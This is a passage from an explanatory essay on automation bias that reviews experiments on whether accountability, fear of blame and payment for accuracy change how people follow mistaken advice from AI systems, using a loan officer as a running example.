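and among those who don't, it is

(10 × 20% + 40 × 60%) / 50 = 52%.

Pilots who said they felt accountable made about half as many errors as other pilots, but this does not show that feeling accountable reduced errors. A pilot who has just checked everything carefully may be readier to say that she felt accountable. The comparison was also made only after the planned one had failed, which increases the risk of a chance finding.

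Two conference papers from 1996 report that people who saw themselves as accountable made fewer errors with automation, but this doesn't establish that accountability caused the improvement. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) summarises one experiment with students and one with commercial pilots. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues) also describes work with two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Its title suggests a causal effect, but its summary compares people by how accountable they felt, not by whether the experimenters had made them accountable.

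Accountability helped the students in 2000 but had no significant effect on the pilots. Pilots answer to airlines, regulators and passengers throughout their careers, so, like the auditors in the research on irrelevant evidence, they may have had little reason to respond to an experimenter's announcement. The experiment with pilots may also have missed a real but modest effect, since a nonsignificant result does not show that the effect is zero.

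To separate these explanations, researchers would need a form of accountability that pilots notice, such as an interview with their own chief pilot about each flight. They could then measure whether these pilots felt more accountable than a comparison group. If they did but didn't check the automated aid more, then careful pilots probably tend to feel more accountable, and the feeling itself doesn't make them check.

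### Choosing job applicants with a faulty dashboard

Kupfer and colleagues, at the University of Graz, studied the question with an office task instead of a cockpit task. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine working in human resources. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants. A dashboard supposedly used AI to rate each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three mistakes in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title.

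Participants could accept the ratings on the first screen but could find the mistakes only on pages with details about each applicant. From there, they could open a transcript of the applicant's answers to a chatbot's questions about personality. The software recorded which pages they opened and how long they stayed.

Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors, so it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be judged by automated processing alone, and that participants had to verify the dashboard's assessment and were responsible for the decision. The researchers told this group to expect questions about their reasoning afterwards, but never asked any.

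The table shows some of the results. The detailed pages contained charts of an applicant's education, abilities and personality.

| | Basic description | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds on transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
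| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warned group opened significantly more detailed pages than the comparison group for the first job, and spent significantly longer on the transcripts for the second job. The responsible group did not differ significantly from the comparison group on any measure of checking. Neither instruction led people to choose better applicants.

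The extra checking may not have helped because some of it was in the wrong place. For the second job, the only significant increases were in the use of the transcripts, where nobody could find the planted mistakes. There was also little room for improvement. The comparison group averaged more than four correct choices, while someone who followed the dashboard would have made three if both overrated applicants were in its top five, so most people apparently caught most of the mistakes without special instructions.

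People who opened more detailed pages made more correct choices, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. But this result has the same weakness as the one for pilots, because careful people may both open more pages and judge applicants better. If so, persuading others to open more pages would improve their choices less than the correlation suggests.

The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly than the comparison group did, at 4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale, although their choices were no better. Two of the four questions in the rating asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking. People who had checked more would therefore score higher even if they judged their choices accurately.

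### Knowing what to look for

Kupfer and colleagues suggest two reasons why their instruction about responsibility failed. The more convincing one is that people who take part in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so the comparison group may have felt responsible too. The other is that people judge better when they answer for the process than for the outcome. This fits poorly, because the researchers had told participants to expect questions about their reasoning, which is a form of process accountability.

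The researchers tested whether the instruction had worked by asking participants how strongly they agreed that they had checked the dashboard because data protection law made them feel responsible. The responsible group agreed more strongly than the others. But the other groups had read nothing about that law, so they could have felt just as responsible and still disagreed.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 31 people in each group, a rough calculation suggests that it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations. For the first job, the responsible group opened about two more detailed pages than the comparison group, but the plausible differences ranged from four fewer to eight more, which would be nearly double the comparison group's number. The experiment also did not show that a warning works better than responsibility,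 because the difference between those two groups was probably not significant either.

An earlier experiment in Skitka's report makes it more plausible that information about errors matters more than a duty to check. In it, 144 students used the flight simulator, alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they must. They told a third group that they must check, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others.

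Neither adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages nor adding a second crew member made a difference, although the experimenters told both crew members they were responsible for watching the instruments. None of the measures reduced omission errors. Even the students who had learned about the errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

A person who must check an aid but doesn't know how it fails can get by with a quick look at everything, while someone who knows that it misreads foreign qualifications can go straight to them. Accountability would probably help a loan officer more if she also saw examples of the system's past mistakes. It might also help more if she had caught some of those mistakes herself, since Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments in which people checked an aid more after experiencing its failures in training. None of these experiments combined such training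 with accountability, so they don't show how much the combination would add.

### Better detection or longer explanations

Accountability can change how people work with an AI system without making them better at noticing its mistakes. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that someone would interview them afterwards, and the other half that he was not collecting data. No authority figure was present during the game. Telling people about the interview changed how much they shared and both players' scores, but it did not significantly change how prepared they felt to justify their decisions or how demanding they found the game.

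*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) apparently reports the same experiment, since the number of people is the same. Accountable people shared more, but sharing measures cooperation, and someone can cooperate more with a partner whose advice is wrong. The two groups also differed in whether they thought anyone was recording their behaviour, so the interview may not have caused the difference in sharing.

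People's later accounts are an even poorer guide to how well they checked. When the pilots in the 1998 study explained their decisions, they often "remembered" instrument readings that should have been there but weren't. A supervisor who read such an explanation would think the pilot had confirmed the automation's message against a second source, and the pilot might believe it too. Similarly, an officer who approves a loan on the computer's advice could write that she compared the applicant's income with his bank statements, when she only remembers what she usually does.

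None of these experiments tested people who had to justify decisions they made with advice from a language model. Explanations are harder to interpret in that case because the model usually gives reasons along with its answer. An officer can copy those reasons into the file or ask the model to write the justification for her. Her explanation may then be longer and better argued than anything she would have written alone, even if she has not checked the advice for mistakes.

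An experiment on this question would therefore have to plant wrong advice and record how often people rejected it, separately from the length or quality of their explanations. It would also have to record how often they rejected correct advice. Suppose officers judge 100 applications as either safe or unsafe, and a language model is wrong about 20 of them. Without having to justify themselves, they reject 8 of the 20 wrong answers and 4 of the 80 correct ones, so they make

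8 + 76 = 84

correct decisions. When they have to write a justification, they become more suspicious and reject 12 of the wrong answers, but also 12 of the correct ones. They now make

12 + 68 = 80

correct decisions. They detect 60% of the wrong advice instead of 40%, and their explanations are probably longer, but the bank ends up with more mistakes than before.

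## Can fear of blame push people to follow the AI?

A loan officer who has to justify her decisions may become more suspicious of a computer's advice, or she may become afraid to reject it. If a loan fails after she followed the advice, she can say that she trusted a system the bank gave her, but if she rejected the advice, she has to explain why she thought she knew better. She may get more of the blame for wrongly rejecting the advice than for wrongly following it, even though the bank loses the same amount either way.

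### What a wrong override costs

Suppose the officer expects these amounts of blame, in arbitrary units.

| | Decision was right | Decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She followed the system | 0 | 4 |
| She overrode the system | 0 | 10 |

Let p be the chance that the system is wrong about an application. She can only approve or refuse, so overriding is right whenever the system is wrong. On average, following brings her 4p units of blame and overriding brings 10(1 − p). Following is safer for her if

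4p < 10(1 − p), that is, p < 10/14 ≈ 71%.

If wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost the bank the same, it would want her to override the system whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. At 60%, she expects 2.4 units of blame for following it and 4 for overriding it, so she protects herself by following advice she believes is probably wrong.

Fear of blame also weakens her reason to check the advice. Evidence that raised p from 10% to 60% would not change what she does, so she gains nothing by looking for it.

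If the bank blamed her equally for both mistakes, the threshold would return to 50%. If it blamed her 10 units for following wrong advice and only 4 for a wrong override, the threshold would fall to 4/14, or about 29%, and she would override too often. Accountability can therefore make her follow the AI too often or override it too often, depending on which mistake the bank blames more. Similarly, people who know an audience's views shift towards what it prefers.

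### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) measured how potential jurors judge these mistakes. In a 2020 online experiment, American adults read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the doctor had either followed bad advice or rejected good advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

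*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table shows the average ratings from both experiments. Higher ratings mean less blame.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
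|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all four groups judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting its advice than for accepting it. But a doctor who rejected this advice also gave an unusually large dose, which people might have disliked anyway. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose removes this problem. In 2020, doctors who gave the standard dose were rated 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it hadn't. For the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.09 and 3.87. The AI's recommendation raised ratings by 1.22 points in both cases, while choosing the standard dose raised them by only 0.68.

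By the same calculation, the AI's support was worth 0.42 points among American adults in 2023, about a third as much. Attitudes to AI may have changed in three years, but the samples and question wording also differed. The asymmetry seems real, but its size is uncertain.

Rejecting unusual advice did not protect the doctor either. In 2020, people judged doctors who rejected it slightly more harshly than those who accepted it, and in the later experiment all three groups judged both kinds of doctor about equally. Fear of blame is therefore most likely to make people defer to an AI when it recommends what most professionals would do anyway. An officer may find it especially hard to reject an ordinary-looking application that the computer has approved.

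The German physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while American malpractice cases can go before a jury. Overall, the physicians were more lenient than the public, but they too judged a doctor less favourably for rejecting standard advice.

These ratings may not match real verdicts, because real jurors would hear experts argue for each side. Both experiments also used a single cancer case and measured blame only after harm had occurred. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is very confident that the AI's advice will hurt a patient may still reduce her legal risk by rejecting it, because she makes harm less likely. In the loan officer's case, this corresponds to a p above 71%.

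### Radiologists who miss what an AI found

Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Bernstein said this could put radiologists in a worse legal position than if they had missed the abnormality without using AI.

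According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if the radiologist had disagreed. Telling the jurors the AI's error rates also reduced the liability they assigned.

Error rates might matter because most warnings can be false alarms when a condition is rare, as with the mammograms in the Nairobi experiment. Suppose an AI flags 116 brain scans and only 18 show bleeding. A radiologist who dismisses all 98 false alarms and one real warning was right 98 of the 99 times she disagreed with the AI. But the 98 patients have no reason to sue, so a jury hears only about the real warning she dismissed. Jurors who aren't told the error rate may assume that the AI's warnings are usually correct.

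In a later experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors considered the radiologist at fault after one review of the scan, compared with 53% after two. The diagnosis was wrong in both cases, so jurors seem to have given credit for the extra care. If a second look reduced the loan officer's blame for a wrong override by the same proportion, from 10 units to about 7, her threshold for overriding would fall from 71% to 64%.

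A second review may catch mistakes, but it could also become a routine people perform to protect themselves. The medical outlet AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether a second review would reduce liability when the AI also misses an abnormality.

### How observers share out blame

Observers may blame a person less for following bad advice because they can also blame the system. Meier, Wylie and Laham (*Who's to Blame?*) found in three studies with 628 people that the more participants blamed a human or a machine for a bad result, the less they blamed the other. Blame depended mainly on whether the human or the machine had broken a norm.

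An AI's advice may not protect people from blame any more than a human adviser's. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) summarises experiments on apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. Advice from an AI reduced the responsibility that people assigned to the human decision-maker, but only about as much as advice from another person did.

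Sometimes an automated system does little to protect people from blame. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people held a supervisor more responsible for an AI's wrongdoing when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. A bank that calls its loan officer the system's supervisor may therefore increase her share of the blame when she follows a mistaken recommendation.

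### When an algorithm is hard to defend

People who must answer for a result sometimes avoid algorithms. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite several studies in which auditors and others gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, especially when inspectors were likely to examine their work. One explanation is that auditors may expect inspectors to question their reliance on an algorithm with known errors, which is hard to defend.

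Their own experiment produced a more complicated result. They asked 410 online workers to estimate the value of a house as if they owned it. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, which is an operating decision. Others needed it for a business loan application, which is a reporting decision and gives people more reason to expect questions about the figure. After making an estimate, each person saw one that was 6% lower, supposedly from either an algorithm or an estate agent. Some also read that 90% of this adviser's estimates were within $5,000 of the sale price. Everyone could then revise their estimate.

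The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice. If someone first says $300,000, sees an estimate of $282,000 and settles on $291,000, she has moved halfway and given the advice a weight of 0.5.

| Adviser and decision | Weight without accuracy figure | Weight with 90% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, operating | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, reporting | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, operating | 0.58 | 0.67 |
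| Estate agent, reporting | 0.58 | 0.79 |

When no accuracy figure was given, people who had to report a value relied on the algorithm more than people deciding whether to sell. This contradicts the simple idea that accountability makes people avoid algorithms. Adding the figure, however, made those reporting a value rely more on the estate agent but not on the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that accountable people notice that 90% accuracy leaves 10% of estimates wrong, and forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's.

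The evidence for this explanation is limited. People reporting a value already gave the algorithm a high weight, so the figure may have had less room to increase it. Among those advised by the algorithm, the difference in the figure's effect between reporting a value and deciding whether to sell was only marginally significant, even on a one-sided test. The difference in accountability was also small. On a seven-point scale, people reporting a value rated their concern about justifying their use of the advice at 3.82, compared with 3.44 among those deciding whether to sell.

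A follow-up with 101 people suggests why accountability might increase reliance on an algorithm. When told to produce an objective estimate for a loan application, 54% chose the algorithm over the estate agent, compared with 37% when asked for an accurate estimate. Participants considered people more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error. A loan officer may therefore follow the algorithm if they fear an accusation of favouritism, but hesitate to rely on it if they fear having to explain a mistake.

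### How responsible people feel

*Check the box!* notes that people tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it, even with an automated system. They may then worry less about being blamed for a mistake, but also have less reason to prevent it.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, defined a person's responsibility as the share of her choices that the system's output does not determine. They calculated it as

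H(X | Y) / H(X),

where X is the person's choice, Y is the system's output and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The top line is the uncertainty that remains about her choice once we know the output. If she always follows the system, her share is 0, and if she ignores it completely, her share is 1. Suppose a system approves half of all applications and a loan officer follows 90% of its approvals and 90% of its refusals. Her share is 47%. If she follows 99% of each, it is only 8%.

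In their first experiment, 60 students sorted rectangles into long and short ones, as if looking for defective products in a factory. The researchers controlled how hard the rectangles were to tell apart, which determined how well each student could do alone. Every student worked with two systems, a weak one that was right 69% of the time and a strong one that was right 87% of the time. The table compares the students' actual share of responsibility with the share they would have had if they had used the systems perfectly. It also shows how large they rated their contribution, from 1 to 7.

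| Student's ability and system | Ideal share | Actual share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students correctly felt that they contributed less when the system was better, but feeling less responsible did not make them follow it blindly. Those with low ability interfered so often that they would have done better by copying the strong system. Nobody asked the students to justify their choices, so the experiment does not show how fear of blame would have affected them.

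A supervisor may see a user's contribution differently than the user does. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) repeated the low-ability task with 30 pairs of students, with one student doing the task while the other watched. Those doing the task rated their contribution at 4.5 with the weak system and 2.5 with the strong one, while observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. Observers saw less difference between the systems. The gap between the two groups was modest, and the observers had no power over the people they watched, but Douer and Meyer warn that managers may blame users who were right to trust a good system.

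Lawmakers also rely on people to supervise AI. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 will require organisations using the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But a loan officer with the authority to override the AI may still hesitate to do so if she expects her supervisor to blame her more for a wrong override than for following wrong advice.

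## Does paying for accuracy reduce reliance on wrong AI advice?

A bank could pay its loan officer for correct decisions to discourage her from following a computer's bad advice out of fear. The bonus would be the same whether she followed the advice or overrode it, so it would not favour either choice. It would also give her a reason to check the advice, because she would earn money by catching a mistake.

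Paying for accuracy could also make people too reluctant to follow advice. In the 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, people paid for accuracy tended to abandon a formula that would have served them better. A bonus is most useful if it improves discrimination, which means people reject more of the wrong advice and keep following the right advice. If it only creates blanket distrust, they reject more of both. Researchers can distinguish these two effects only if the AI in the experiment is often right and often wrong.

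### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning problems like the one about the bat and the ball. Each problem appeared beside a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which people could consult or ignore. Without telling them, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one on each problem, with a short explanation in both cases.

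Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. Their first experiment had 359 participants and offered no bonus. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when its answer was wrong they followed it about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people without it (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale).

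The third experiment tested whether people would scrutinise the chatbot more if correct answers were rewarded. Of the 450 online participants, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had solved it. The other 212 received no bonus or feedback. Everyone did one of the seven problems, at a random point, without the chatbot.

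| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, after consulting | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice overridden, after consulting | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Problems solved, chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Problems solved, chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Problem solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The bonus and feedback more than doubled how often people overrode wrong advice, and people also followed right advice slightly more often. The gap between how often they overrode wrong advice and how often they overrode right advice grew from about 7.5 percentage points to 34.5, which is good evidence that they got better at telling wrong advice from right. But they still followed more than half of the wrong advice they asked for.

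The improvement in accuracy is harder to attribute to more careful use of the chatbot, because the accuracy figures include problems on which people never consulted it. Among people who used it once or not at all, accuracy on the problems where it was set to be wrong rose from 41.9% to 59.9%, and catching its mistakes can explain little of that rise. People also improved by about 22 percentage points on the problem without the chatbot, compared with about 15 points when it was set to be wrong. Much of the gain therefore came from people reasoning better in general.

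The override rates may not be strictly comparable between groups. They cover only the problems on which someone consulted the chatbot, and the bonus and feedback may have changed who consulted it and when. For example, people with feedback may have saved the chatbot for certain problems.

### Was it the money or the feedback?

The same people received both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The two may also have worked only in combination.

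Feedback probably mattered a great deal. Someone who copies a wrong answer and immediately sees that it is incorrect learns that the chatbot makes mistakes, a warning the comparison group didn't get. Feedback also shows people that the obvious answer to this kind of problem is often wrong, which would help them even without a chatbot.

The size of the improvement supports the same conclusion. In Nairobi, a chance to earn a month's income raised scores on similar problems by about 10 points compared with a small bonus, so 20 cents and a lottery ticket seem unlikely to have produced a 22-point rise by themselves. This comparison is rough because the participants and problems differed, and Shaw and Nave compared their bonus with no bonus.

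Money may still have given people a reason to act on what they learned from the feedback. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare four groups that receive only the bonus, only the feedback, both or neither. The answer matters to a bank because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. If the improvement depended on immediate feedback, a bonus alone would help the officer much less than these results suggest.

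### Paying people who could say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the payment without adding feedback. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always decline to answer, which is often sensible when a detail is so easy to forget.

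The researchers chose these details because people rarely write about them online, so a language model is likely to make up an answer. In the first experiment, people could consult a live model, Step 3.5 Flash. In the later ones, they saw stored answers from the first experiment, with one of three picked at random for each question. Even before any money was involved, access to the AI greatly reduced how often people declined to answer, from 36% of questions to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second.

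In the next three experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything if they declined. The table shows the results of the experiment with 843 people, in which those with money at stake saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
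| Declined | 31.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Correct | 27.8% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 40.5% | 32.4% | 87.8% | 76.2% |

When there were no stakes, access to the AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 11%. Some people must therefore have accepted the AI's answer to questions they would have got right by themselves, not only to questions they would have declined. Only two of the AI's 18 stored answers, a green turtle and a white uniform, matched anything the researchers accepted as correct. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored about 11% on average, almost exactly what these participants scored.

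With the AI available, stakes raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. They also reduced how often people asked for advice, from an average of 5.27 questions out of six to 4.53. Without the AI, stakes did not improve accuracy, presumably because trying harder doesn't help people recall a detail they never noticed, such as the colour of a uniform. The gain among people with the AI therefore probably came from relying on it less. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked for answers elsewhere, but people without the AI could have done that too, and their scores did not rise.

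The other two experiments with stakes produced similar gains. In one, with 812 people, stakes raised the share of correct answers among those with the AI from 10% to 17%. In the other, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, and stakes raised the share from 7% to 14%. Money therefore led people to reject advice they had seen, as well as to ask for less of it.

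### Why the prediction about stakes failed

Marcoccia and colleagues had expected stakes to make people decline to answer more often, since a wrong guess would cost them money. They also expected this effect to be weaker when the AI was available, because people would be tempted to respond anyway after seeing a fluent answer. In statistical terms, they predicted an interaction, meaning that the effect of stakes would depend on whether the AI was available.

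The experiments did not find that the AI significantly weakened the effect of financial stakes. In the experiment with 843 people, stakes raised the rate of declining by 8.9 percentage points without the AI and by 6.2 with it. This difference is in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.506), and the other two experiments found no significant interaction either. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI and the stakes acted largely independently. The AI made people much less willing to decline and stakes made them a little more willing, whether or not the other was present.

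This conclusion is less firm than it sounds. A rough calculation from the published estimate suggests that the AI could have weakened the effect of stakes by as much as 11 points or strengthened it by about 5. The result also depends on how the effect is measured. Stakes made people about 1.3 times as likely to decline without the AI, but more than four times as likely with it, because so few people with the AI declined when no money was at stake. By that measure, the AI seems to have made people more responsive to money, the opposite of the prediction. People with the AI and money at stake still declined only 8% of the questions, while those without the AI declined 41%.

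The experiment with 812 people, which also measured confidence, suggests why a penalty had so little effect. Under this payment rule, a person should answer whenever she thinks she has more than a 50% chance of being right. People with both the AI and stakes reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If we treat that as a probability, they expected to gain

0.735 × 10 − 0.265 × 10 = 4.7 cents

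per question. In fact, 17.3% of their responses were correct and about 80.9% were wrong, so on average they lost

0.809 × 10 − 0.173 × 10 ≈ 6.4 cents.

Participants may have cared about the money but still not declined because they thought the answer was probably right. In that case, multiplying the gains and losses by ten would not have changed their decision. Larger stakes would help only if they led people to question the answer before deciding how confident to be. Marcoccia and colleagues tested only modest payments and say they don't know whether larger ones, or a risk to people's reputations, would have more effect.

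### Better discrimination or blanket distrust

In the film experiments, the advice was almost always wrong, so people did better by using it less, and someone who distrusted all AI would have scored as well as someone who could spot a made-up answer. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time. Blanket distrust would have led people to override more of its right answers, but they overrode fewer when paid for accuracy.

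A calculation with Shaw and Nave's figures shows how much this matters. Without the bonus and feedback, people followed 87.6% of right advice and overrode 20.0% of wrong advice. When half the advice is right, they responded appropriately in

(87.6 + 20.0) / 2 = 53.8%

of cases. With the bonus and feedback, the figure was about 67.3%. Now suppose that the bonus and feedback had instead made people reject 22.3 percentage points more of all advice. They would still have overridden 42.3% of wrong advice, but would have followed only 65.3% of right advice. They would then have responded appropriately in

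(65.3 + 42.3) / 2 = 53.8%

of cases, exactly as before. An experiment with only wrong advice could not have distinguished this useless change from the useful one.

Blanket distrust does more harm when the AI is more accurate, so a bank with a good system has more to lose from an officer who becomes suspicious of everything. If the same rates applied to an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would respond appropriately in about 81% of cases without the bonus and feedback, in 87% if these helped them tell good advice from bad, and in only 63% if these made them distrust all advice. The rates would probably change, though, because people who rarely see a mistake may check less.

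Neither experiment shows how often current AI systems make mistakes, because the researchers arranged the errors. Shaw and Nave set their chatbot to give wrong answers, and Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that their model almost always got wrong. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

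### Paying people to check good and bad advice

To test whether money alone helps people tell right advice from wrong, researchers need to pay them without giving feedback and show them both kinds of advice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,784 online workers in *Bias in the Loop*. The workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and judged whether the figure was correct. The workers were told that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them. Only the last seven judgments were scored, on four wrong figures and three right ones. Half of the workers were told beforehand that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee.

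The bonus did not meaningfully change accuracy, the number of errors workers missed, or the number of correct figures they rejected. But the incentive was weak. If everyone had the same chance of winning, it was worth 7.5 pence on average, and workers who doubted they could reach the top tenth had little reason to try harder.

The task may also have needed knowledge more than effort. Workers caught 82% of spelling mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Time spent on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, so the task looks like a poor candidate for a bonus by the test Ho and colleagues proposed for online work. This is uncertain, because slower workers were somewhat more accurate once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences between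 people.

Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than the bonus did. Those who were sceptical of AI and automation missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures. They were more accurate overall because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. With a more reliable AI, the same scepticism could have lowered their accuracy.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for accuracy did not improve raters' overall accuracy, with or without AI help. On items the AI got wrong, the bonus seemed to raise unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.049). Among raters with the bonus, those who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgments still did significantly worse on these items than those who worked unaided. Money may help unaided people with difficult cases, but here it did not stop the AI's mistaken reasoning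 from misleading those who saw it.

### Making advice easier to check

Earlier experiments help explain why money reduces reliance on wrong advice in some tasks but not in others. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer, or of doing the task themselves, against what they stand to gain. If so, higher pay should reduce over-reliance, and so should making the answer easier to check.

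Researchers tested this by having people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. The AI named the exit it predicted, and some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. In the fourth experiment, 114 people each solved hard mazes, earning $0.01 per correct answer on half of the mazes and $0.50 on the other half. People accepted wrong predictions less often at the higher rate. However, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance more than two and a half times as much as the fiftyfold increase in pay.

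Suppose that a person values her time at 10 cents a minute, that the AI is wrong about one maze in five, and that checking always reveals the mistake. If it takes her 30 seconds to check a prediction by solving the maze herself, this costs her 5 cents of time. Checking raises her chance of being right by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if

0.2V > 5, that is, V > 25 cents,

where V is the payment for a correct answer. A payment of 50 cents is enough, but 1 cent is far too little. If a highlighted path lets her check in 5 seconds, her time costs about 0.8 cents, and any payment above roughly 4 cents is enough.

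In a small exploratory comparison, Vasconcelos and colleagues made mistakes even easier to see by turning the path blue once it had crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong prediction. In their last experiment, 76 people could earn 100 credits for solving mazes with only the AI's prediction, or accept fewer to see an explanation too. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions such as "left, left, up", so they were evidently willing to pay for advice that was easier to check.

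The effect of pay may have been larger than usual because everyone worked at both rates and could easily see the difference. The test of the bonus also counted only how often people accepted wrong predictions, so it can't rule out that higher pay made them reject right ones too. Rejecting predictions indiscriminately is less likely in a maze than in most tasks, though, because people can follow the path to see whether it reaches the exit.

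Paying for accuracy can lead people to check an AI's advice, but it helps most when checking gives them an answer. This may also explain part of the difference between the later experiments. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer to the bat-and-ball problem can add up the two prices. Someone who doubts an AI's claim about a film can't confirm it without remembering the scene, and a worker who doesn't know the rules for reporting emissions may study the table without learning whether the AI is right.

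A bank could therefore display the applicant's payslip next to the income figure the computer used, so a loan officer who is paid for accuracy can compare them in seconds. It could also offer her a bonus for decisions she makes without the computer.

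## Can a bonus for independent work correct over-reliance on AI?

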